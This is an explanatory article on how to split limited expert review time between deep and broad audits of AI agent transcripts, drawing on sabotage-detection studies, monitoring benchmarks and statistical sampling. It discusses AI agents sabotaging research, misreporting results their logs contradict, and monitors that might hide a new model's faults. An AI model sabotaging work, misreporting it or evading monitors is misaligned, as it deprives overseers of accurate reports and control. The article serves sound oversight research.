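# Depth and breadth in auditing AI systems with limited human review time

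## The problem of dividing a fixed number of expert hours

Auditing an AI system means reviewing records of what it did and judging whether any of it was harmful, deceptive or defective. Software can do part of the judging. For the rest, AI developers, government institutes and outside auditors rely on people who know a field well enough to recognise a bad result that looks like a good one, and whose time is limited. These experts can read many records quickly or a few slowly. Factory inspectors and financial auditors have long faced the same choice, but AI systems now produce records so fast that even a well-staffed team leaves most of them unread. How the team divides its hours largely determines which failures it finds.

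### What people review, and why their time runs short

The usual record of an AI agent's work is a transcript, a log of everything the agent wrote, did and received during one task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next. Some transcripts run to thousands of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines one run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. About 89% of them were in work the lead agent had delegated to sub-agents, so anyone who read only the lead agent's output would have missed most of what happened. A reviewer of such a run needs subject expertise and must connect events that are far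 apart in the log.

Reviewers also examine smaller things, such as a single email that an agent is about to send. Software engineers read pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Other reviews cover whole research projects. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people with varying machine learning experience to read a project's code, logs, results and final report and judge whether a researcher had deliberately corrupted the project.

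AI systems produce plenty of work to review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Producing the work now takes computing but almost no human time, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An organisation can buy more computing at short notice, but adding expert reviewers takes longer. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to have a subject expert's qualifications and also go through the kind of induction a new technical employee gets.

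*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code review at one company as AI-authored changes grew to about 90% of the total. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Approvals without comments roughly doubled, which suggests that people also looked less closely, though a reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves no comment either. Reversals of earlier changes grew more slowly than changes overall (1.4 times against 1.8 times per developer), which gives no sign of collapsing quality but leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

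Some firms have concluded that people should not review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review. Anthropic's figures are evidence against going that far. In a retrospective test, an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. It would have missed the rest, although the test doesn't show that people would have done better, since all of these bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time.

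### Basic terms

A *case* is one unit of review, such as the transcript of one agent's task or one pull request. The *review budget* is the fixed number of expert hours available in a period. For example, four people who can each spare 25 hours a week have a weekly budget of 100 hours. *Depth* is the expert time spent on each case, and *breadth* is the number of cases people examine. The sabotage study prioritized depth. Three to six auditors separately reviewed each project, so its 104 audits covered only 22 research projects. Each audit took 90 minutes of active work, for a total of 156 hours.

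*Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain a failure. If 100 transcripts out of 10,000 contain one, prevalence is 1%. It tends to be far higher in experiments than in ordinary use. In the sabotage study, 12 of the 22 projects were corrupt. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it.

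A *monitor* is an automated check that scores how suspicious each case is and takes little enough compute to run on all or most cases. It can be a lightweight classifier, like those that OpenAI runs over a model's internal activity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, or a second language model that reads the transcript. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested as suspicion scorers rate an agent's steps from 1 to 10, and the operator picks the threshold at which a case goes to audit. Monitors can greatly reduce the number of cases that people need to review. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor went through tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and that about 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in ten thousand, raised moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from the company's own deliberate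 tests, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them.

A *trusted monitor* is one that its operators have reason to believe is not itself hiding failures. A developer might have an older and weaker model read the transcripts of a new one, reasoning that the older model is not capable of carrying out a deception. A monitor built from the new model could share the fault that the developer is looking for. However, using a weaker model has a drawback, because more capable models tended to identify more of the planted flaws across the nine AI auditors that Shenoy and colleagues tested.

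The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that a monitor or a reviewer flags. Because a deployer can investigate only a limited number of harmless cases, Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by how many harmful cases each one catches while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. A 10% rate is high for a team with few reviewers. Among 10,000 transcripts, nearly all of which are sound, it would mean about 1,000 false alarms, and with 100 expert hours the team would have six minutes for each.

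People raise false alarms as well. In a study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 30 of 55 audits of corrupt projects and 17 of 49 audits of sound ones. If those audits are counted as flags and the same rates held at a prevalence of 1%, only about 1.6% of flags would be correct. The study told auditors to expect half the projects to be corrupt, and they would presumably flag less if they expected so few. The 1.6% is therefore more an illustration of how low prevalence can make most flags false than a forecast.

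### Three aims of review

Teams review for different reasons, and a division of hours that serves one reason can be nearly useless for another.

One aim is to find at least one failure. A single confirmed case can be enough to stop a release or start a wider investigation, and a second adds much less. Bodkin and colleagues design their proposal for comprehension audits around this aim. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to see whether they understand what their AI tools produced, and a failing grade pauses any release that depends on that research. If a share p of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. Bringing that chance below 1% takes 17 audits if p is 25% and 90 if p is 5%. The calculation treats failures as independent and counts only those that an audit would recognise.

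A team may instead want to estimate how common failures are, for example to learn whether a new model misbehaves more than the last one. It then has to choose cases at random, because the most suspicious transcripts don't show how common failures are in the rest. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want some of their audits drawn at random, though auditors would choose others on signs of risk. The team also has to know how often its reviewers err. At the rates found in the sabotage study, auditors would flag 34.7% of what they read if no projects were corrupt and 34.9% if 1% were. The team could not distinguish these two situations with any realistic number of such audits, so it may do better to use its hours to make each verdict reliable.

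The most demanding aim is to stop every harmful case. Suppose a laboratory has 400 contributions, 100 of which would fail an audit. Seventeen random audits will almost certainly find at least one failure, and on average will find about four of the 100. That is enough evidence to halt everything and investigate further, but it gives no protection against the other 96.

Stopping harm also imposes a deadline, because data that an agent has sent out cannot be recalled. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the harmful goal. In their benchmark, the median window was ten messages when a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two messages when a malicious instruction reached the agent inside, say, an email. Experts who read a sample at the end of the week would be too late, so stopping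 harm requires a monitor on every case and some means of blocking the agent. The experts then spend their hours on the cases that the monitor holds up.

### A running example

Suppose a developer's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a week and its reviewers have 100 hours a week to review them. An equal share would be 36 seconds per transcript. But before reviewers can find anything, they have to understand what the task was and what the agent was supposed to do, and this *setup time* is 15 minutes per transcript. Setup for all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, or 25 weeks of the reviewers' time.

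Once setup is over, a reviewer who searches for t hours has a 1 − e^(−2t) chance of finding a failure that is present, where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to find the failure in any minute of searching and takes half an hour on average to find it. The chance is 39% after 15 minutes, 63% after half an hour, 86% after an hour and 98% after two. A function that relates time spent on a case to the chance of finding a failure that is present is called a *detection curve*.

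All these numbers are illustrative, and the curve probably overestimates how often reviewers succeed. It assumes a 92% chance of finding a flaw within 90 minutes, including setup. Auditors in the sabotage study, who also had 90 minutes, fully identified the planted flaws in 17% of their opportunities. The example also assumes that reviewers never flag a sound transcript, which the same study contradicts.

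The 100 hours are enough for 200 half-hour reviews or 25 four-hour reviews. The comparison below assumes randomly chosen transcripts and, in its last two rows, a failure prevalence of 1%, or 100 failing transcripts a week.

| | Half-hour reviews | Four-hour reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 200 | 25 |
| Share of the week's transcripts | 2% | 0.25% |
| Hours that go to setup | 50 | 6.25 |
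| Chance of finding a failure in a case that has one | 39% | 99.9% |
| Chance of finding at least one failure in the week | 55% | 22% |
| Failures found in an average week, out of 100 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Half-hour reviews are clearly better for finding at least one failure, even though they spend half the time on setup and miss most of the failures in the cases they cover. They are also better for estimating prevalence. If 200 half-hour reviews find nothing, the team can say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below about 3.8%, whereas 25 clean four-hour reviews only put it below about 11%. But the 3.8% limit depends on the curve's estimate that reviewers catch 39% of failures in a quarter of an hour of search. If they catch only 20%, the limit rises to 7.4%. The four-hour limit hardly depends on the curve's exact shape, so long as nearly four hours of search finds almost all failures. Neither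 plan is adequate for stopping each harmful case, because both let more than 99 of the 100 failures through.

Breadth does better than depth in the table, but that result depends on three things, and a change in any of them can overturn it or make it irrelevant.

The detection curve most directly affects the choice between short and long reviews. If a failure never shows up in the first hour of search, half-hour reviews will miss it no matter how many the team does, while four-hour reviews will still find nearly every failure in the cases they cover.

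How much a small sample can reveal depends on how the harm is spread across transcripts. When hundreds of transcripts each contain a little of it, a random sample will probably include some of them. When one transcript contains all of it, neither plan is much use, because the half-hour plan has a 0.8% chance of finding that transcript in a given week and the four-hour plan has a 0.25% chance.

The remaining factor is how informative the monitor's scores are. Suppose the one bad transcript is among the 25 that the monitor scores as most suspicious. Reviewers who spend four hours on each of those 25 will almost always find it, while reviewers who spend half an hour on each of the top 200 will read it but fail to recognize it as bad six times out of ten.

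## Depth: what more time on one case finds

Half-hour reviews did well in the running example because its detection curve rises steeply at first, so reviewers who stop early have already done the most productive part of the search. If real curves start to rise later, the best review length changes, and if they level off well short of certainty, long reviews lose much of their value. Evidence on the shape of real curves comes from journal peer review, software inspection and a little recent work on records of AI-related research.

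### Shapes of the detection curve

The detection curve, D(t), gives the chance of success after t hours of search. In the example, D(t) = 1 − e^(−2t), so returns fall from the start. The first quarter-hour of search adds 39 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 24, the third 14 and the fourth 9. Reviewers work just as well in the fourth quarter-hour as in the first, but by then they have probably already found the failure, if there is one.

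Reviewers can't find some failures by reading alone. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, gives the example of a paper that states a relative risk (how many times more common a disease is in one group than in another) as 1.70 when the intended value is 1.07. Both numbers look reasonable. A reviewer with the data and the code could find the error by rerunning the analysis, so the detection curve would have a threshold, staying at zero until the rerun is ready and then jumping. The same problem arises when an agent reports a result that its own logs contradict, because the report looks fine until somebody compares it with the logs. Journal reviewers seldom get the data or the code, and without them the curve for this kind of error stays at zero.

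The chance of finding an error can also level off below certainty as review time increases. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which 607 peer reviewers received trial reports with nine major errors added and found an average of 2.6. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the averages for the three reports ranged from 2.58 to about 3, so one unusually hard report does not explain the result. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who put eight errors into a paper and found that no reviewer spotted more than five.

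These reviewers were probably not skimming. In a training trial at the *British Medical Journal*, which *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* includes in its analysis, reviewers spent an average of 109 to 117 minutes on a manuscript. If the reviewers in the planted-error test took about as long, they found less than a third of the major errors in nearly two hours. That result covers only one amount of review time, though, and reviewers chose when to stop. Some might have found more in a third hour.

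Whether another reviewer would help depends on why a curve levels off. If the first reviewer does not know enough to recognise a certain kind of mistake, a colleague with other knowledge might see it quickly, but no reader will find a failure if the record lacks the evidence, however long they look.

### The best depth when cases are alike

Suppose that all cases are equally likely to contain a failure and equally hard to search. A budget of B hours pays for B/(s + t) cases, where s is the setup time per case and t is the search time. If p is the prevalence, the expected number of failures found is

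p × B × D(t) / (s + t).

The budget and the prevalence only multiply the result, so the best search time per case is the t that maximizes D(t)/(s + t), detection divided by total time including setup. This time is the same for a team of two as for a team of fifty. It is also the same at 1% prevalence as at 10%, unless reviewers become less attentive when failures are rare.

At the maximum, D′(t) = D(t)/(s + t), where D′(t) is the rate at which detection is rising. Reviewers should therefore leave a case once another minute on it would add less detection than the average minute of the whole review, including setup. With the example's curve and 15 minutes of setup, the condition becomes e^(2t) = 1.5 + 2t, which gives t ≈ 0.43 hours, or about 26 minutes of search after setup. Each case then takes 41 minutes, so the 100 hours cover 147 cases, and reviewers find 58% of the failures in them.

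The table compares this with much shorter and longer searches, at a prevalence of 1%. The last two columns use different curves. In one, the search finds nothing for the first hour and then follows the example's curve. In the other, reviewers can recognise only half of all failures.

| Search time after setup | Cases reviewed | Detection, example's curve | Failures found per week | Found if nothing shows in the first hour | Found if half are unrecognisable |
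|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 286 | 18% | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 26 minutes | 147 | 58% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 hours | 44 | 98% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Six-minute searches do badly because setup takes 71 of the 100 hours. Two-hour searches also do badly, because the second hour raises detection only from 86% to 98% and reviewers could have spent it on another case.

Searching each case for anywhere between 15 and 45 minutes finds more than 90% as many failures as the best search time would, so a team with a curve like this does not need to know it precisely. The best search time also does not change very much when the inputs change. If setup took an hour instead of 15 minutes, the best search time would rise from 26 minutes to 45. If failures took two hours to find on average instead of 30 minutes, it would rise to 55. With no setup, the best plan would be to look at as many cases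 as possible, each for as short a time as possible.

A threshold has a larger effect. In the formula it acts as extra setup, since reviewers must spend that time on each case before they can find a failure. A one-hour threshold raises the best search time to about 1 hour 49 minutes, and the team then reviews 48 cases and finds 0.39 failures a week. A team that kept to 26 minutes would find none and could not tell why from its results.

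The choice is harder when a team faces both kinds of failure. Suppose half of all failures follow the example's curve and the other half appear only after an hour. A team that searches each case for 26 minutes then finds 0.42 failures a week. The best single depth, about 87 minutes, raises the total only to 0.45, but 0.17 of that 0.45 are failures that the shorter searches would never have found. If those failures tend to be more serious, the longer search is clearly better.

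A ceiling on the share of failures that reviewers can recognise doesn't change the best search time, because it lowers the chance of detection by the same factor at every search length. But it makes a clean result weaker evidence that failures are rare. Twenty-five clean four-hour reviews put prevalence below about 11% if long reviews find nearly every failure, but only below about 23% if half of all failures are unrecognisable.

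### Reading speed and defects in software

To apply the rule, a team needs a curve measured on its own kind of case. A rough substitute is software engineers' data on the share of defects people find at different reading speeds.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) written under the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own designs and code and record the defects. Reading speed affected the share of defects removed in review, even after they allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which draws on courses in the same method,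 reports that design reviews caught 53% of design defects.

Reviewing code at 200 lines an hour allows 18 seconds a line and still leaves a third or more of the defects in place. These programmers were also reading their own work, so they needed far less setup than an outsider would. The findings are consistent with a ceiling on what more time can find, although the programmers may also have missed some defects because they had misunderstood the task.

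These results do not show that 200 lines an hour is the best use of a limited budget. To know that, we would also need the share of defects found at a faster rate, such as 400 lines an hour. Ignoring setup time, reviewers working at 400 lines an hour would find more defects per hour if they found more than half as many per program as those working at 200. The share of defects removed matters to people reviewing their own programs because they intend to read every line, but a team that will leave most of its cases unread should care about the number found per hour.

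A larger study at Cisco, the networking company, covered 50 developers and 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months, according to CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*. Reading that much code at 200 lines an hour would have taken 16,000 hours, or 320 hours per developer. The programmer Conley quotes a result, apparently from the same study, that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. Above 450 lines an hour, the number of defects found per line was below average in 87% of cases.

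That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Clean code is quick to read and has few defects, so some of the fast reviews may have found little because there was little to find. The study's authors also had a commercial interest, since the developers used the authors' review software. Conley also mentions that reviewers become less effective after about an hour, which seems believable regardless of the other findings. The running example assumes a constant chance of success per minute, which is probably too optimistic for the later parts of a long sitting. Teams could split long reviews into several sittings, but they would have to repeat some of the setup.

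### What auditors found after 30, 60 and 90 minutes

Shenoy and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, come closest to measuring a detection curve for the kind of record that AI research agents will produce. The projects they used came from a human researcher working with coding agents, who stood in for a future AI system. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes of active work, the auditors each time gave a probability that the project was corrupt and five guesses about what was wrong with it, each with a proposed fix.

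Few real reviewers would have as much support as these auditors did. In 93 of the 104 audits, the auditor started with two AI-written audits of the same project, and in the other 11 with one. Auditors could also use any AI assistant released by June 2026, run experiments with no limit on computing, and stop the clock while experiments or assistants ran unattended.

The study measured whether auditors could tell corrupt projects from sound ones and whether they could say what was wrong. It measured the first with AUROC, which is the chance that an auditor gave a higher probability of sabotage in a randomly chosen audit of a corrupt project than an auditor gave in a randomly chosen audit of a sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. To measure the second, graders checked the auditors' guesses against the planted flaws. Auditors had 155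 opportunities to identify a flaw across all the audits of corrupt projects.

| | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Flaws fully identified | 22 | 27 | 27 |
| Flaws partly identified | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Flaws missed | 122 | 120 | 114 |

The gain in AUROC between 30 and 90 minutes has a 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.24, so the extra hour may have helped a good deal, done nothing or made things worse. The interval for the final score, 0.37 to 0.77, includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. At the end, the auditors' median probability of sabotage was 54% for corrupt projects and 40% for sound ones. Answering 50% every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error than the auditors had. A team could catch more sabotage by acting on weaker suspicion, but a 30% cut-off flags 73% of the sound projects along with 82% of the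 corrupt ones.

The auditors made most of their correct diagnoses early. They had fully identified 14% of the flaws after half an hour and 17% after an hour and a half. If they had kept finding the same share of the remaining flaws every half hour, they would have reached 37%. In one project, all five auditors correctly diagnosed the same flaw within half an hour, but after another hour none had even partly identified either of the two other serious flaws.

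Some of the flattening comes from auditors changing their minds. Of the 22 full identifications at 30 minutes, only 13 were still full at 90. Each report had room for five guesses, so an auditor could drop a correct guess to make room for a new one, though inconsistent grading may also explain some of the changes. Counting every flaw that an auditor fully identified in either the first or the last report gives 36 of 155, or 23%, which is above the 17% for the last report alone but still well below 37%. On this evidence, there is a low limit to how many flaws an individual auditor can identify.

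Auditors had made most of their correct diagnoses at a point when their overall suspicion was no better than a coin toss. This can happen because honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and questionable choices, so an auditor who finds a flaw still has to decide whether it is deliberate and whether it changes the conclusion. A short review may therefore provide most of the benefit if the aim is only to find defects, but 90 minutes was not enough for auditors to judge intent reliably.

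Under the best-depth rule, 30 minutes is the best of the three measured times for finding flaws, because full identifications per hour of active work were about 2.4 times as high as at 90 minutes. Active work excludes report writing, for which auditors had up to 45 minutes at each stop. If every report took 45 minutes and a 90-minute audit needed only one at the end, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The comparison is also biased by an amount that is hard to estimate, because the auditors knew they had 90 minutes and may have spent the first 30 getting oriented.

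In 51 of 93 accounts of how they worked, auditors mentioned some validation experiment or reanalysis, but only eight mentioned a new long experiment. Their spending on experiments correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of serious flaws they identified. Auditors chose which experiments to run and may have run more when they were stuck, so we can't infer from this correlation what a full rerun of each project would have found.

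### More time or more readers

A team that wants to go deeper into a case can keep the same reviewer on it or bring in another. Under the example's curve, splitting an hour of searching between two reviewers doesn't improve the chance of finding a failure. Two reviewers who each search for half an hour both miss it with probability e^(−1) × e^(−1) = e^(−2), the same as one reviewer searching for an hour, and the second reviewer has to repeat the setup. Splitting the time helps only if one reviewer's curve levels off while another reviewer would still find something.

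Shenoy and colleagues used their 30-minute reports to compare the two options. They scored the reports on serious flaws, meaning those that would significantly distort the conclusion if left uncorrected, and gave half credit for a partial diagnosis. When they pooled several reports, they gave each flaw the best grade it had received in any of them.

| Total active time | One auditor | Several auditors, 30 minutes each |
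|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 18.4% | 31.6% (two auditors) |
| 90 minutes | 25.2% | 39.0% (three auditors) |

The differences were in the same direction for less serious flaws: 21.6% against 25.9% at 60 minutes, and 18.4% against 35.3% at 90 minutes. The short audits did better even though each auditor had to learn the project separately.

The auditors' findings only partly complemented each other. A single 30-minute report scored 20.9% on serious flaws. If each auditor independently had that chance of finding each flaw, two reports combined would score 37% and three would score 51%. The actual scores are lower, presumably because auditors tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

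A team can rely on this comparison only so far, because the researchers made it after the fact, from people who had all planned for 90 minutes, and did not randomly assign anyone to a short or a long audit. The comparison also leaves out writing time, which again favours the short audits. If each report takes 45 minutes to write, three short audits would take 3 hours 45 minutes and one long audit 2 hours 15 minutes. But two short audits would take 2 hours 30 minutes and score 31.6%, against 25.2% for the long one, so writing time alone does not seem to explain the result.

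The pooling rule is a bigger problem, because it uses the known answer to pick out the correct diagnoses. A real team with three reports would have 15 guesses and no answer key. On a sound project, all 15 would be false leads. On corrupt projects, only 64 of the 259 guesses with a recorded confidence matched a planted flaw. Auditors' confidence helped little in telling which guesses were right, since the median was 30% for those that matched and 20% for those that didn't.

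The same study gives some indication of how much is lost at this step. The two AI-written audits that most auditors received at the start would have scored 38.2% on serious flaws if pooled in this way. Auditors who started from those audits and had 90 minutes to improve on them averaged 26.5%. They often left correct suggestions out of their reports. A plan to use several readers therefore also needs time for someone to test what they suggest.

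Adding a second auditor seems to help more than giving the first one more time. A second 90-minute audit raised the pooled score on serious flaws from 25.2% to 37.9%, a gain of 12.7 points, while extending a single audit from 30 to 90 minutes had added 4.3 points. A third full audit raised the score to 45.4%, and pooling all the available audits (three to six per project) raised it to 50.0%. There is some reason for caution, because in software inspection larger teams have not consistently found more defects than smaller ones.

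The extra reader can be an AI model. One audit by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44.1% on serious flaws, and pairing it with a human audit raised the score to 52.0%. Pairing it instead with a second audit by the same model, under different instructions, raised the score to 55.9%. These differences are uncertain because the study covered only ten research questions, and its comparisons of the best models with people do not rule out equal performance. People also fully identified one flaw that none of the nine AI auditors identified even in part. Still, a second AI audit is attractive for a team short of expert hours because it uses none of them, at least if the team can trust the model.

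Adding more readers still left some flaws undetected. Sixteen of the 33 planted flaws were not even partly identified by any human auditor. Five of the 17 serious flaws were missed by every person and AI model in the study.

### More time or more evidence

Extra time on a case is worth more if reviewers use it to obtain evidence they lacked before. For example, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the output of four AI systems that carry out research automatically, including one they had built. Each of 706 records paired a claim with one kind of support it needed: the literature behind the idea, the code that ran, or the experimental results. A language model with a fixed budget classified each record as supported, mismatched or unverifiable. A record could be mismatched because a result was credited to an addition to an existing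 model when the code had replaced that model entirely.

The fixed-budget audit confirmed 17 mismatches and could not verify 198 records, 28% of the total. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reassess all 198 with web access and a wider search for evidence. It classed 135 as supported and 35 as mismatched, and left 28 unresolved. The expanded review found about twice as many mismatches in these records as the original audit had found in the whole set.

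Extra effort seems well spent on records that a first review cannot settle. For the three systems that the researchers had not built, the fixed-budget audit reached a verdict on 172 records and found mismatches in 14, or 8%. Expanded review of the other 172 records found mismatches in 34, or 20%. Still, most of the claims that the first review could not verify turned out to be fine, and a team that treated missing evidence as proof of a failure would have been wrong about two times in three.

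The second review had access to more material, so its extra findings can't be attributed to time alone. It also left out the 491 records that the first audit had classed as supported, so it couldn't find any mismatches among them. Language models made all of these judgments. People checked only 20 selected records and changed six labels, all to "supported", which suggests that some of the 35 mismatches could be false alarms. In five of the six, the reviewers had recovered a record of what had run or the results of a completed run, so more time with the original evidence would probably not have settled them.

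## Breadth: what more cases find

Second readers and reruns take time that a team could spend on transcripts nobody has opened. How much the team loses by reviewing fewer transcripts depends on what it wants to learn. Thorough reviews of a few hundred random transcripts will probably reveal a failure that occurs in 1% of them, but estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes well over a thousand.

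### Finding at least one failure

Suppose the team picks cases at random. A review turns up a failure if the case contains one, which has probability p, and if the reviewer recognises it, which has probability d. Here p is the prevalence and d is the height of the detection curve at the time spent. Each review therefore succeeds with probability pd, n reviews all come up empty with probability (1 − pd)^n, and the chance of finding at least one failure is

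1 − (1 − pd)^n.

Setting this equal to a target C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − pd).

At a prevalence of 1% and a target of 95%, reviewers who never miss a failure need to review 299 cases. Reviewers who search each case for 26 minutes, the best search time in the running example, find 58% of the failures in the cases they review, so they need about 519 cases. Reviewing that many takes about 350 hours, or three and a half weeks of the team's whole budget.

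| Search time after setup | Chance of finding a failure that is present | Cases needed | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 18% | 1,652 | 578 |
| 26 minutes | 58% | 519 | 352 |
| 2 hours | 98% | 304 | 684 |
| 3 hours 45 minutes | 99.9% | 299 | 1,196 |

A team that compared plans by the number of cases would choose the longest reviews and wait 12 weeks for an answer it could have had in under four. When pd is small, the hours needed are about 3(s + t) / (p × D(t)), where s is setup time and t is search time. The search time that yields the most failures per hour therefore also reaches 95% soonest.

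Each additional week of searching adds less than the one before. One week of 26-minute searches covers 147 cases and gives a 57% chance of at least one find. Two weeks raise the chance to 82%, three to 92% and four to 97%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same team would need about 5,200 cases and 35 weeks to reach 95%, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

The number of transcripts the agents produce hardly affects how many cases reviewers need to read. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts fail, perfect reviewers who never draw the same transcript twice need 294 cases instead of 299. If the agents produced ten million transcripts a week at the same prevalence, 299 would still be enough. A team with fixed hours can therefore keep its chance of noticing a 1% failure rate as output grows, although the number of failures it leaves unread grows too.

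Animal-health authorities use the same formula to check whether a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a plan for a cattle infection, using a blood test that detects 80% of cases. Inspectors must sample 106 herds to have a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 3.5% of herds are infected. The 80% figure is based on experiments and later field trials. A preliminary field study in Bulgaria had found 59%, which would raise the number of herds to 144.

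Reviewers detect problems less reliably than a blood test does. Auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage study had a detection rate of 17%. At that rate and 1% prevalence, reviewers would need about 1,700 audits of 90 minutes each, or 2,600 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 0.3% of sound transcripts would have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 519 reviews, so the team can't assume its first flag is a real failure. On average, those reviews would find three real failures and raise 1.5 false alarms, and spending four hours checking each flag would add only 18 hours. But if reviewers flagged sound transcripts as often as the sabotage study's auditors flagged sound projects, there would be almost 180 false alarms. Checking those would take about 700 hours, twice as long as the original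 reviews.

### What a clean sample shows

When reviewers find nothing, the team can still put an upper bound on prevalence. If the prevalence is p, the probability that n perfect reviews all find nothing is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can then say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 reviews. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation for samples of more than about 30.

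Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its place in drug regulation today. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that when a trial reports no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, which matters at least as much for AI audits.

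When reviewers miss some failures, the limit becomes 3/(nd), so halving the detection rate d doubles the limit, just as halving the number of cases n does. After one clean week of 147 reviews, the limit is 3.5%. A team that forgot about missed failures would calculate 2%. Four clean weeks lower the limit to 0.9%, but only if the agents and their tasks stayed the same throughout. If the developer switched to a new model after the second week, each model has only two clean weeks of reviews and a limit of about 1.7%.

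The limit for a subgroup depends only on the reviews of that subgroup. If 30 of 300 thorough reviews covered agents with access to payment systems, the limit for those agents is 10%, regardless of the results of the other 270.

The limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate. A failure that nobody has seen may be far rarer than 3/n, or may not exist, and a small sample gives a high limit whatever the true rate. Drug regulators have this problem when they use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects found only after a drug went on sale, since it can make some of them look more common than they are.

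A team can't infer much about the failure rate from a single find either. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, which covers the design of disease surveillance, notes that one positive test does not show that prevalence is above the level the survey was designed to detect. If 0.1% of cases were failures, 299 reviews that never missed a failure would still find at least one 26% of the time. A team that took such a find as proof of a 1% failure rate would overestimate the rate tenfold.

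No sample can prove that the rate is zero. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that proving a herd free of infection would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Transcript reviewers don't have a perfect test or enough time to review every transcript.

### Sample sizes for comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues apply the formula to their comprehension audits with d set to 1, which assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. The table shows the number of audits needed for three different probabilities of at least one failing grade.

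| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. It can be small because the failure they mainly worry about, a general loss of understanding across a laboratory, would affect a large share of contributions. Auditors still examine each contribution in depth, studying the code, the results and the development history before a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. If failures were rarer, Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs to choose which contributions to examine.

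The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random, without using any such signs. Good signs would help them find a failure sooner, but a habit of choosing well-documented projects would delay this. Auditors who have prepared an audit may normally decide that the meeting is unnecessary, but as a safeguard, the proposal requires them to hold it if the contribution was chosen at random.

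Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent. This assumption matters little if auditors draw each contribution separately from the full list, even if all the failures come from a few teams. It matters a lot if they pick a few teams and audit several contributions from each. If a quarter of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it, 17 audits spread over four randomly chosen teams have a 68% chance of finding a failure, compared with 99% for 17 contributions drawn separately. The chance is lower because all audits of the same team give the same result, so the auditors have only four independent samples.

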